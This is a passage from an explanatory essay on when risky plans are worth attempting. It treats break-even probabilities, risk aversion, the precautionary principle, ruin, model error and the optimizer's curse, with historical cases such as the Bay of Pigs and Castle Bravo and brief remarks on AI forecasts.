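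*Rational risk‐aversion* also points out that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's allows an attitude to risk that varies with the stakes. With r(p) = p², the threshold is 71% whether the units are cents or millions of lives. People who think high stakes in themselves call for more confidence would need a different theory.

Buchak (2019) speculates in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That roughly corresponds to raising p to the power 2.5, which gives a threshold of 76% in the example. If she is right, caution alone can't justify raising the threshold from 50% to 99%.

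Buchak would use that extreme weighting when choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown. A driver whose rear seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix the belts. In Buchak's simplified climate model, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and are otherwise worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but is otherwise worth 0. Not limiting them has a slightly higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With the extreme weighting, limiting them is clearly better, at about −248 against −764. Buchak admits that she can't explain why people should default to caution rather than boldness on others' behalf, but she thinks this fits how they judge such decisions.

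Neither kind of risk aversion makes a difference when the plan and the default are gambles on the same two outcomes, as they were for the struggling company considering a merger. No matter how its owners value survival or weight probabilities, they should prefer whichever course makes survival more likely. Risk aversion raises the threshold only if the default is safer than the plan. It therefore has a limited effect in arguments like Bostrom's about superintelligence, which also cover risk-averse people, because the default there is deadly too.

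### Rules that ignore probabilities

Maximin is a rule for people who don't know the probabilities, under which they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, attempting the plan could bring 0 and the default brings 50, so under maximin they should never attempt it, even if someone later showed that it had a 99.9% chance of success. But if the default could also end at 0, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin can't be used to choose between the options. A patient with an untreated AVM is in that position, since either a bleed or surgery can kill her.

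Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Someone who attempts a plan that fails regrets the loss, L, and someone who leaves alone a plan that would have worked regrets the missed gain, G. Under this rule, one should attempt a plan whenever G exceeds L, whatever p is. In the running example G and L are equal, but with S at 101 the plan would pass even with a 1% chance of working.

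In this simple case, minimax regret gives the same answer as calculating expected value on the assumption that every plan has an even chance of success, because G exceeds L exactly when L / (L + G) is below 50%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, criticises the general form of that assumption, the Principle of Insufficient Reason, as essentially arbitrary. If people have no information about the probabilities, they have no reason to think them equal. Under minimax regret, the publisher from earlier, whose gain is a hundred times the loss, would have to print every manuscript, whatever its chance of success.

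Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both rules as forms of precaution, but they can lead to opposite choices. If B is 10 instead of 50, maximin still favours leaving the plan alone, because 10 is better than 0. Minimax regret favours attempting it, because the attempt could gain 90 and lose only 10. Buchak rejects both rules for ignoring too much, since maximin depends only on the worst outcome and minimax regret only on the largest regret.

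### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. Strong versions resemble maximin, the rule of avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version, based on three conditions under which John Rawls had thought maximin reasonable. Gardiner thinks people should follow maximin when they have no reliable information about the probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could lead to an outcome they could hardly accept.

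In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein repeats, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of the $100. But the first option might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the other option nearly always brought the slap. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, and according to Hopster, everyone working on the principle seems to agree on this. Without that requirement, anyone could block a plan by imagining a disaster it might cause.

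Sunstein objects that removing the worst case can itself impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits or create new risks of unknown size. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to release a barely tested vaccine during a lethal epidemic. The vaccine might injure millions of people, and withholding it might let the epidemic kill millions. A rule against any option that could end in catastrophe would forbid both releasing the vaccine and withholding it.

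Gardiner's version avoids this objection only because it doesn't apply to the case. It applies only when decision-makers care little about the possible gains, and the ministry cares a great deal about what the vaccine could achieve. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to any plan that is meant to prevent one catastrophe and might cause another.

Where the three conditions hold, the break-even formula usually leads to the same decision as Gardiner's principle. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, the plan needs a 99% chance of success. Anyone who thinks failure is more than 1% likely should refuse, and doesn't have to estimate p more precisely. The principle therefore works as a shortcut for plans with little to gain, and it is persuasive mostly because the gain is small. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental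 cases, and argues that a handful of different precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it will probably make people worse off. He allows exceptions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating those cases.

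### Ruin and repeated gambles

Fourteen mountains are higher than 8,000 metres. A climber who has a 95% chance of surviving each one has less than a 49% chance of surviving them all, since 0.95^14 is about 0.488. To have a 95% chance of surviving all fourteen, she would need about a 99.6% chance on each.

She could still be right to attempt any of them at 95%. If she died on the first mountain, she would lose the other thirteen and the rest of her life, so L has to include all of that. If she has included it and still wants to climb, she is at least consistent. She would be mistaken to judge each climb as though nothing came after it. A country can make the same mistake even if no one person does. If each of fourteen successive governments accepts a 5% risk of a ruinous war, the country is more likely than not to have one.

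Ruin can also come from many small losses, even in a favourable game. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) describes an investor with 100 units who repeatedly stakes one unit, at even odds, on a bet that she wins 50.5% of the time. If she keeps playing indefinitely, she has about a 13.5% chance of losing everything. The risk is higher when prizes are large but rare. If an investor wants to triple her money and each bet returns 1% on average, her chance of ruin is 13% when a win pays as much as a loss costs, and 64% when it pays twenty times as much.

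John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet that comes up again and again. Under the Kelly criterion, one chooses the fraction f that makes the expected logarithm of one's wealth as large as possible. For a bet at even odds that one wins with probability p, this means maximising

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

To make her money grow fastest in the long run, a gambler offered repeated even-money bets should stake a fraction f = 2p − 1 of it each time, where p is her chance of winning. If p is 60%, she should stake 20%. Staking everything on each of ten such bets maximizes her expected wealth, at about 6.2 times what she started with, but gives her a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Even staking 40% each time would tend to shrink her money in the long run.

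Some people cite the Kelly criterion as a reason never to take a gamble that could destroy humanity, since it rules out staking everything when there is any chance of losing. Others reply that the criterion only maximizes expected utility for someone who values money logarithmically. A person who values money differently has no reason to follow it, and its long-run advantage doesn't apply to a choice made once.

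The critics are right about the mathematics. Taken literally, the logarithm makes losing everything infinitely bad, so no chance of success short of 100% would be enough. If the default could also end in ruin, both options are infinitely bad and the criterion can't rank them. But the point about the climber still applies to a single choice. People should ask how many similar gambles will follow, and include in L what they would lose if they were ruined.

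When failure is survivable, being able to repeat a gamble is a reason to take more risk. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 on heads with a sure $4. People might reasonably disagree about a single flip, but over a long series almost everyone should prefer flipping, because it pays about $5 per flip on average.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more extreme case. A gamble that has a one in a thousand chance of winning 1 million, and otherwise loses 10, has a slightly higher expected value than a sure 990. Over millions of rounds the wins would outweigh the losses, but someone who can play only once will almost certainly lose. The paper quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that because people live only once, they have good reason to avoid choices that will probably make their lives go badly. On this view, a plan that someone can attempt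 only once may need a high p, not just one above p*.

Monton's argument applies best to decisions that will shape everything afterward, and it is weaker for small risks. Buchak points out that people should evaluate whole series of choices, and most lives contain many gambles, even if none is repeated exactly. A life can include a failed business, a bad house purchase and an unwise move abroad and still go well on the whole.

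### When there is little left to lose

Suppose a man owes a violent lender $100 by morning and has only $50. If he brings less than the full sum, he will get the same beating as if he brought nothing. The only game he can find pays even money, and he wins each bet 45% of the time. If he bets all $50 at once, he has a 45% chance of paying the debt. If he instead bets a smaller fixed amount each time until he has $100 or nothing, his chances are worse.

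| Stake per bet | Chance of turning $50 into $100 |
|---|---|
| $50 | 45% |
| $25 | 40% |
| $10 | 27% |
| $1 | About 0.004% |

The figures come from the formula for gambler's ruin that Whelan reviews. With $1 stakes, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (0.55/0.45)^50)

On average, the gambler loses ten cents of every dollar he stakes. The smaller his stakes, the more bets he needs, and the more likely he is to end up close to that average. In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that in an unfavourable game of this kind, no strategy has a better chance than what they called bold play, in which the gambler stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In Whelan's calculations, rare, large prizes also help in a losing game but hurt in a winning one. With an average return of −1% on each bet, an investor trying to triple her money has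 a 98% chance of ruin at even odds, but a 71% chance if a win pays twenty times the stake.

Bold play is consistent with the break-even formula. In dollars, the default is halfway between failure and success. But for the man in debt, having $50 in the morning is no better than having nothing, so L is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. This would not hold if the lender accepted part payment.

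Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown, who work in investment management, applied similar reasoning to ice hockey in 2018. A team that is losing near the end of a game can replace its goaltender with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to score but far more likely to concede a goal into its empty net. Since losing by two goals is generally no worse in the standings than losing by one, conceding does little harm. Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal behind should pull its goaltender with about six minutes left, much earlier than coaches usually did. Coaches may have waited to protect themselves, since fans and owners can forgive a narrow defeat more easily than a rout that followed an unusual decision.

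### Gambling for resurrection

A leader's personal interests can also make him too bold. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed this problem, called "gambling for resurrection", in 1994. A president whose war is going badly may expect to lose office if he accepts poor terms now. Fighting on will probably end in a worse defeat, but he would lose office then too, and the war might still turn around.

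Suppose victory is worth 100 to the country, a settlement now is worth 50 and a crushing defeat is worth 0. If fighting on has a 20% chance of victory, its expected value is 20, so the country should settle. For the president, victory is also worth 100, but a settlement and a defeat are both worth 0 because either would end his career. The country's break-even probability is 50%, while his is zero. Fighting on is therefore the better choice for him, even if he is neither reckless nor misinformed.

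The owners of an insolvent bank are in a similar position. They get nothing if they close it today, and if they make a risky loan that isn't repaid, depositors or taxpayers bear the extra losses.

Punishing the president for a crushing defeat would help somewhat. If defeat also brought a prison term that he valued at −25, his threshold would rise to 25/125, or 20%. Making it easier for him to stop could help more. If settling preserved enough of his reputation to be worth 40 to him, he would need a 40% chance of victory before fighting on. But the threat of removal that can encourage a leader to prolong a failing war also discourages him from starting one, so if voters are known to forgive leaders for settling failed wars, leaders may start more wars.

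When someone defends a gamble by saying there is nothing left to lose, it therefore matters whose situation is hopeless. A general who says the army will collapse unless it attacks may be right, but it may be his own position that is hopeless rather than the army's.

### Desperate plans and expected doom

Sometimes a person thinks the default is hopeless for everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects advanced AI to kill all humans unless something changes. In 2022 he warned people who shared his pessimism against desperate and unethical schemes. He argued that such a scheme generally means doing something bad and then almost certainly dying anyway. If humanity does survive, he thinks it will be because something went unexpectedly well while people with resources, information and good reputations were watching for it. A scheme that damages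 those reputations makes survival less likely in the cases where there was still hope.

The formula for a default that is itself a gamble supports part of this. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%. A desperate scheme would raise it to 10% if it worked, but the scandal would lower it to 1% if it failed. The break-even probability is 0.01/0.09, or about 11%. A scheme with a 1% chance of working would nearly halve the overall chance of survival, from 2% to about 1.1%. People who say that everyone will probably die anyway may be right, but failure would still reduce the small chance of survival that remains, and in this example that loss outweighs the scheme's small chance of success.

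The source of the remaining hope matters too. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that disaster is certain by default. In the other 10% of cases, she is wrong about the danger and humanity has a 60% chance of survival, or 6% overall. Her scheme would do no good in those cases, and by destroying trust it would lower the chance of survival there to 30%, a loss of three percentage points overall. If she reasons as though doom were certain, she will overlook this loss, because all of it falls in the cases where she is wrong.

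But to make up for those three points, the scheme would need to work in only about 3.3% of the hopeless cases. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore a strong argument against schemes that have almost no chance of working or would do great damage if the pessimist were mistaken, but a much weaker one against a gamble with a modest chance of success and little effect on anything else. The patient who will otherwise die within the month isn't making the mistake he describes. Her doctors can base both her prognosis and her chance of surviving the operation on earlier patients. Nobody has such records for schemes to prevent human extinction, and people who feel cornered may overrate their own plans.

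Yudkowsky also thinks people imagine they must be getting something in return for giving up their ethics. The dying patient accepts a dangerous operation because surgeons have some evidence that it works, and the danger is not part of that evidence. Likewise, having to deceive or injure someone to carry out a plan counts against the plan and doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

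## Estimating the chance of success and the cost of failure

Surgeons can estimate p from what happened to earlier patients. When nobody has tried a plan, people have to estimate its chances by reasoning, which may be wrong.

### How a mistake in the reasoning limits confidence

Suppose a team of engineers concludes that its plan is certain to work, but there is a 10% chance that their analysis has a serious flaw. If it does, the plan has only an even chance of working. The overall chance of success is then

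0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Anyone who accepts those figures can be at most 95% confident in the plan, even though the plan is certain to succeed if the analysis is right. The 10% is the **model error**, the chance that the reasoning behind a probability estimate is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general rule. A report that estimates the probability of some event X really gives the probability of X if the report's argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

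P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The second term covers the possibility that the argument is flawed, which limits how high a break-even probability any plan can meet. The table shows the largest chance of a serious flaw that a plan can tolerate, assuming the plan is certain to work if the analysis is sound and has a 50% chance of working if it isn't.

| Break-even probability | Largest tolerable chance of a serious flaw |
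|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Model error changes middling estimates very little. If the engineers had said 60% instead of 100%, a 10% chance of a flaw would have lowered the figure only to 59%. The even chance of success assumed for a flawed model is a placeholder. The success rate of similar plans is a better figure, if it is known. If only a quarter of them have worked, the engineers' "certain" plan has a 92.5% chance of success.

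Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in disasters that experts consider almost impossible. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. No human argument seems reliable enough to support such a number.

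Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the experts had overestimated the danger. But if their estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Likewise, if someone says a plan is almost certain to work, almost any other estimate of its chance of success is lower, so allowing for mistakes makes the plan look worse.

### How often arguments fail

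Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how common mistakes are. Biomedical journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong drug dose about 1% to 2% of the time, although a patient's life could depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors. Auditors found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets in everyday use.

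These rates differ so much partly because they count different things. Most spreadsheet errors probably wouldn't change anyone's decision, while many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A planner needs to know the chance of a flaw big enough to change the answer, and none of these rates measures that directly. But a rate of 10% is plausible for a complicated plan. If an analysis has ten steps and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 9.6%.

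Mistakes can enter through the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's theory led him to wrongly estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He worked from the planet's temperature and how it conducts heat, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth, so checking his arithmetic again wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

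The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, shows how these errors can add up. One worry was that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more strange matter. Physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that the argument was flawed would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had estimated.

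The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if the planet had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion still held.

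Ord and colleagues apply their argument to the Large Hadron Collider by supposing that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. If the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They find no basis for such a low figure and conclude that the report shouldn't be treated as final. This step is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in an argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. But they are right that somebody has to defend a figure for the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and people seldom do.

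They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. They add that some tiny probabilities can be trusted, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million.

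Independent arguments can raise the limit. If two arguments for the engineers' plan each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. The plan could then have up to a 99.5% chance of working. But two teams that learned the same theory and used the same data may well make the same mistake. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest having other people repeat the calculations, looking for different theories that give the same answer, and having a "red team" argue for the danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively.

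### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006) pointed out in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose among several plans, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by an average of 0.85.

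Now suppose a ministry is comparing ten plans, each of which really has a 50% chance of working. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best-looking plan will seem to have about a 65% chance of success. If the break-even probability is 60%, at least one plan will appear to clear it about 82% of the time, although none of them really does. (Something similar happens when several people judge the same plan and the most optimistic one can act alone.)

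Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The ministry should move each estimate toward the average for plans of that kind, and move it further when the estimate is less reliable. If the true chances have a standard deviation of σ around that average, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of τ, the share of the difference from the average to keep is

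σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose plans of this kind work half the time on average, and their true chances of success have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A careful team estimates that plan A has a 65% chance, with a typical error of five points. A hurried team estimates that plan B has a 75% chance, with a typical error of twenty. The ministry should keep four-fifths of A's difference from the 50% average but only one-fifth of B's. This gives A a 62% chance and B a 55% chance, so A is the better choice despite its lower original estimate. The reliability of an estimate therefore matters even when the ministry must act now or never. Decision theory treats a reliable 60% and an unreliable 60% alike only if the person deciding has already made this adjustment.

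The method depends on knowing how similar plans usually turn out. According to a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This lets analysts estimate the average and the spread from the options they are comparing. It works for ten road schemes but helps much less with a plan unlike any tried before.

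Smith and Winkler reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) that a simulation error in their original paper had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment in some cases. Their general finding still held that people are less disappointed, on average, when the options' true values differ a lot.

### "A fair chance" in Cuba

People can also interpret the same verbal estimate differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the wording.

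Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" but gave no number in their memorandum, which is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. According to the journalist Peter Wyden's history of the invasion, David Gray, the general who led the evaluation, had in mind about a 30% chance. That number would have told readers that the plan would probably fail, whereas "a fair chance" sounds more encouraging.

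The rest of the memorandum contained many reasons for doubt. The ground force had about 826 men, only 18 of whom were specifically responsible for supplies, and its rifle companies had never practised landing from the sea. Castro had 32,000 soldiers and police and at least 200,000 militia. The Chiefs thought the landing itself should succeed, but that the Cuban army could eventually defeat the force without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports, and asked for a team of officers to inspect the force.

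According to the State Department's later *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs saw a fair chance of success if significant local support developed within the first two days. The sentence in their conclusions does not include that condition, although elsewhere they stress the importance of local support.

The plan also shows how steps that each seem likely to work can leave a poor chance of overall success. The air strikes had to disable Castro's planes, the exiles had to get ashore, they had to hold the beachhead, and Cubans had to rise up in support. If each step had a 75% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan had a 32% chance. Someone who read the memorandum one paragraph at a time could find several statements that an operation "should be successful" without noticing how low the overall chance was.

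In April 1961, Castro's forces defeated the invasion within three days and captured more than 1,100 of the exiles. This doesn't show that 30% was too high, because a plan with a 30% chance usually fails. The planners had also moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs from the site the Chiefs had assessed, near the town of Trinidad. The Chiefs do seem to have misjudged the consequences of failure. They wrote that even if the plan didn't immediately achieve everything, it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow, but he stayed in power for more than forty years.

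A number would have avoided the ambiguity, but numbers can be badly wrong too. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost a shuttle on two of them, or about one in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing even one shuttle in 135 flights would have been little more than one in a thousand.

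### Castle Bravo and the size of the harm

A plan can also go wrong because people underestimate how much harm it could do. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to 6 to 7 megatons (million tons) of TNT and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8, and the website they relied on, Nuclear Weapon Archive, gives a best guess of 6 within that range. The explosion was nearly twice as large as even the highest of these predictions.

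Only 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, the isotope the designers were counting on, and they didn't realise that the rest, lithium-7, would also add greatly to the explosion. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the scientists understood the underlying theory but left out an important reaction. They stress that it happened in a hard science, in an experiment everyone knew had high stakes.

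Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached people on nearby islands, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The unexpected size of the explosion was only one reason people were exposed. In 1952, before their first large hydrogen bomb test, the Americans had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship, but that test left surprisingly little fallout nearby. Partly because they gave too much weight to this one good result, planners thought they could carry out the 1954 tests without evacuating the neighbouring atolls.

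The designers were right that the bomb would work, but they misjudged its other effects, which lowered the value of success, S. In other plans, the overlooked harm comes with failure and increases L. Either mistake makes the true break-even probability higher than the estimate.

People can allow for such a mistake by averaging over the possible losses instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose a plan has a gain of 90 and a most likely loss of 10, so it appears to need a 10% chance of success to break even. If failure has a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 100 instead, the average loss is 19 and the break-even probability rises to 17%. If the larger loss is 1,000, the average loss is 109 and the break-even probability is 55%. The small chance of a very large loss then affects the result more than the most likely loss does, which is a reason to estimate both.

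### What assassination attempts changed

Historians can rarely measure G or L for a political plan, because they can't see what would have happened if nobody had tried it. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) addresses this problem for assassinations by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Comparing countries where someone killed the leader with countries where nobody did would be misleading, because people are more likely to try to kill leaders in wars and other crises. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. In 1939, bad weather forced Adolf Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him.

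Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They left out coups, and plots that never led to an attempt. They found 298 attempts, including 251 in which the assassin used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. To check whether luck decided the outcomes, they compared conditions in the year before successful and failed attempts. Conditions were similar on measures such as democracy, war and the leader's age, and only population differed significantly.

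Killing an autocrat made a transition to democracy 13 percentage points more likely than trying and failing to kill one. It also raised by 19 points the share of later leadership changes that followed legal procedures. The effect on democracy was still there ten years later, but much weaker after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions.

The effects on war were less clear. Killing the leader of a country already in a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths made the war about 25 percentage points less likely to continue, though the evidence for this is weak and doesn't hold up in data from after 1946. In smaller conflicts, killing the leader made the fighting more likely to intensify. Jones and Olken found no sign that an assassin's success affected whether new wars started.

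Comparing success with failure measures S minus F, the denominator in the break-even formula. It doesn't show where the default lies between them. The comparison would look the same whether a country became more democratic after an autocrat died or less democratic after he survived and cracked down.

To separate these effects, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to similar years without any. This comparison is less reliable, because a country where someone tries to kill the leader may differ in ways the data don't capture. They found that most of the effect came from successful attempts. Compared with years without an attempt, killing an autocrat made a transition to democracy 13 percentage points more likely, while a failed attempt made it about one point less likely. Success raised the share of later leaders who took power lawfully by 16 to 21 points, and failure lowered it by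 six or seven. Many of the estimates for failed attempts were small enough to be due to chance.

These figures give a rough break-even probability for someone who cares only about democracy. For transitions, the gain is 13 and the loss is one, so an attempt needs about a 7% chance of success. For lawful changes of leader, it needs between 22% and 30%. About a quarter of serious attempts succeeded, which is well above break-even by the first measure but only about level with it by the second. This fits Jones and Olken's conclusion that attempts make a country's future more uncertain but bring at most modest gains in democracy on average.

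The calculation shows how a loss that looks negligible can matter, since failure affected a country's institutions much less than success did but was three times as common. It isn't an argument for assassination, because it leaves out the killing itself and the harm to bystanders. Bombs, for instance, killed the leader in only 7% of attempts, compared with about 30% for guns, yet left several times as many other people dead or wounded.

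The economist Erik Meyersson compared successful and failed coups in a similar way and found that overthrowing a democratic government harmed economic growth, while the effects of coups in autocracies were less clear. Luck explains less about which coups succeed than about which assassinations do, because plotters with more of the army behind them are more likely to win. Those plotters may also govern differently afterward.

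### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters have them, but nobody can check how often predictions of human extinction come true.

Nearer-term predictions about AI can be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests.

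These results concern a few related questions, so one general mistake about the speed of progress could explain most of them. They don't show that the same people are wrong about whether AI will be dangerous. Someone can correctly expect rapid progress and still misjudge how hard the resulting systems will be to control.

If people tend to underestimate AI progress, a safety project that needs ten years of work before superintelligence arrives is less likely to succeed than its supporters think, so p is lower. But the default may also be worse, because society has less time to prepare, and that may lower the break-even probability. A general warning that forecasters have been too confident is therefore not enough to decide whether to go ahead with a particular plan.

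Even when the evidence is poor, decision-makers need an estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares judging the danger of AI with the decision to launch *Challenger*, noting that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. In most risk management, people have to get rough, contested probabilities from experts. When doing nothing is one of the options, people who refuse to estimate are still making a choice.

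*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers "Pascal's mugging", the problem that someone could demand almost anything by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection but doesn't show that the claims are well calibrated. Still, if informed estimates range from 5% to 50%, model error matters less than for a claim of near-certainty. A developer who says that a system is 99.9% safe has to show that the safety case almost certainly has no serious flaw.

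### Where to put a safety margin

Whether to require a margin above the break-even probability, say ten percentage points, depends on what the margin is for. If the worry is that overconfidence has inflated the estimate, p should be lowered, and if people dislike risk even when the estimate is right, the threshold should be raised. Adjusting both for the same worry would count it twice.

Suppose success is worth 100, the default 50 and failure 0, and engineers tell an official that a plan has an 85% chance of working. She thinks there is a 20% chance that their analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the plan would have a 40% chance. Her own estimate is

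0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76

The break-even probability is 50%, but she is cautious and weights probabilities by Buchak's function r(p) = p², which raises her threshold to 71%. Her estimate is 76%, after taking off nine points because engineers are usually too optimistic. Since this is above the threshold, she should approve the plan. If she also adds ten points to the threshold for the engineers' optimism, she will correct for it twice and reject the plan, because the threshold will be 81%.

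Ord and colleagues note that people disagree about whether to follow expected value or be more cautious. Ord and colleagues can estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong without settling that dispute.

Subtracting the same margin from every estimate is also a poor way to correct for overconfidence. If there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the plan would then have a 50% chance of success, an estimate of 99% should fall to 94%, but one of 60% should fall only to 59%, and one of 20% should rise to 23%. The correction should also be larger when choosing the best of ten plans than when choosing the better of two.

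A margin can still be practical when the person deciding cannot correct the estimates. A regulator who receives hundreds of safety cases from companies, and knows that these cases tend to be too optimistic, may set a higher bar for all of them. This penalises a company that has already corrected its figures, so the regulator should say that the bar includes an allowance for optimism and tell companies how to show that their figures don't need it.

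Several people can also lower the same estimate out of caution, without knowing that the others have done so. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of working. The engineer cuts her estimate by a tenth, her manager cuts it by another tenth, and so does the minister's adviser. The minister is told 66%, and may then demand a margin of his own. If the break-even probability is 70%, he will turn down a plan he ought to accept. It would be better for each of them to pass on an honest estimate, with the reasons it might be wrong, and let the minister decide how cautious to be.

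## Waiting, testing and proceeding in stages

The minister may be able to wait until he knows more before approving the plan or turning it down. **Option value** is what someone gains by keeping a choice open.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year brought the idea into environmental economics. Both papers were about choices such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore.

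Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. Building it this year instead of next would bring in an extra 10 from electricity. From next year on, the dam will turn out to be worth either 80 more than the untouched valley or 60 less, with equal chances, and by then biologists will know which. Building now is worth

10 + 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

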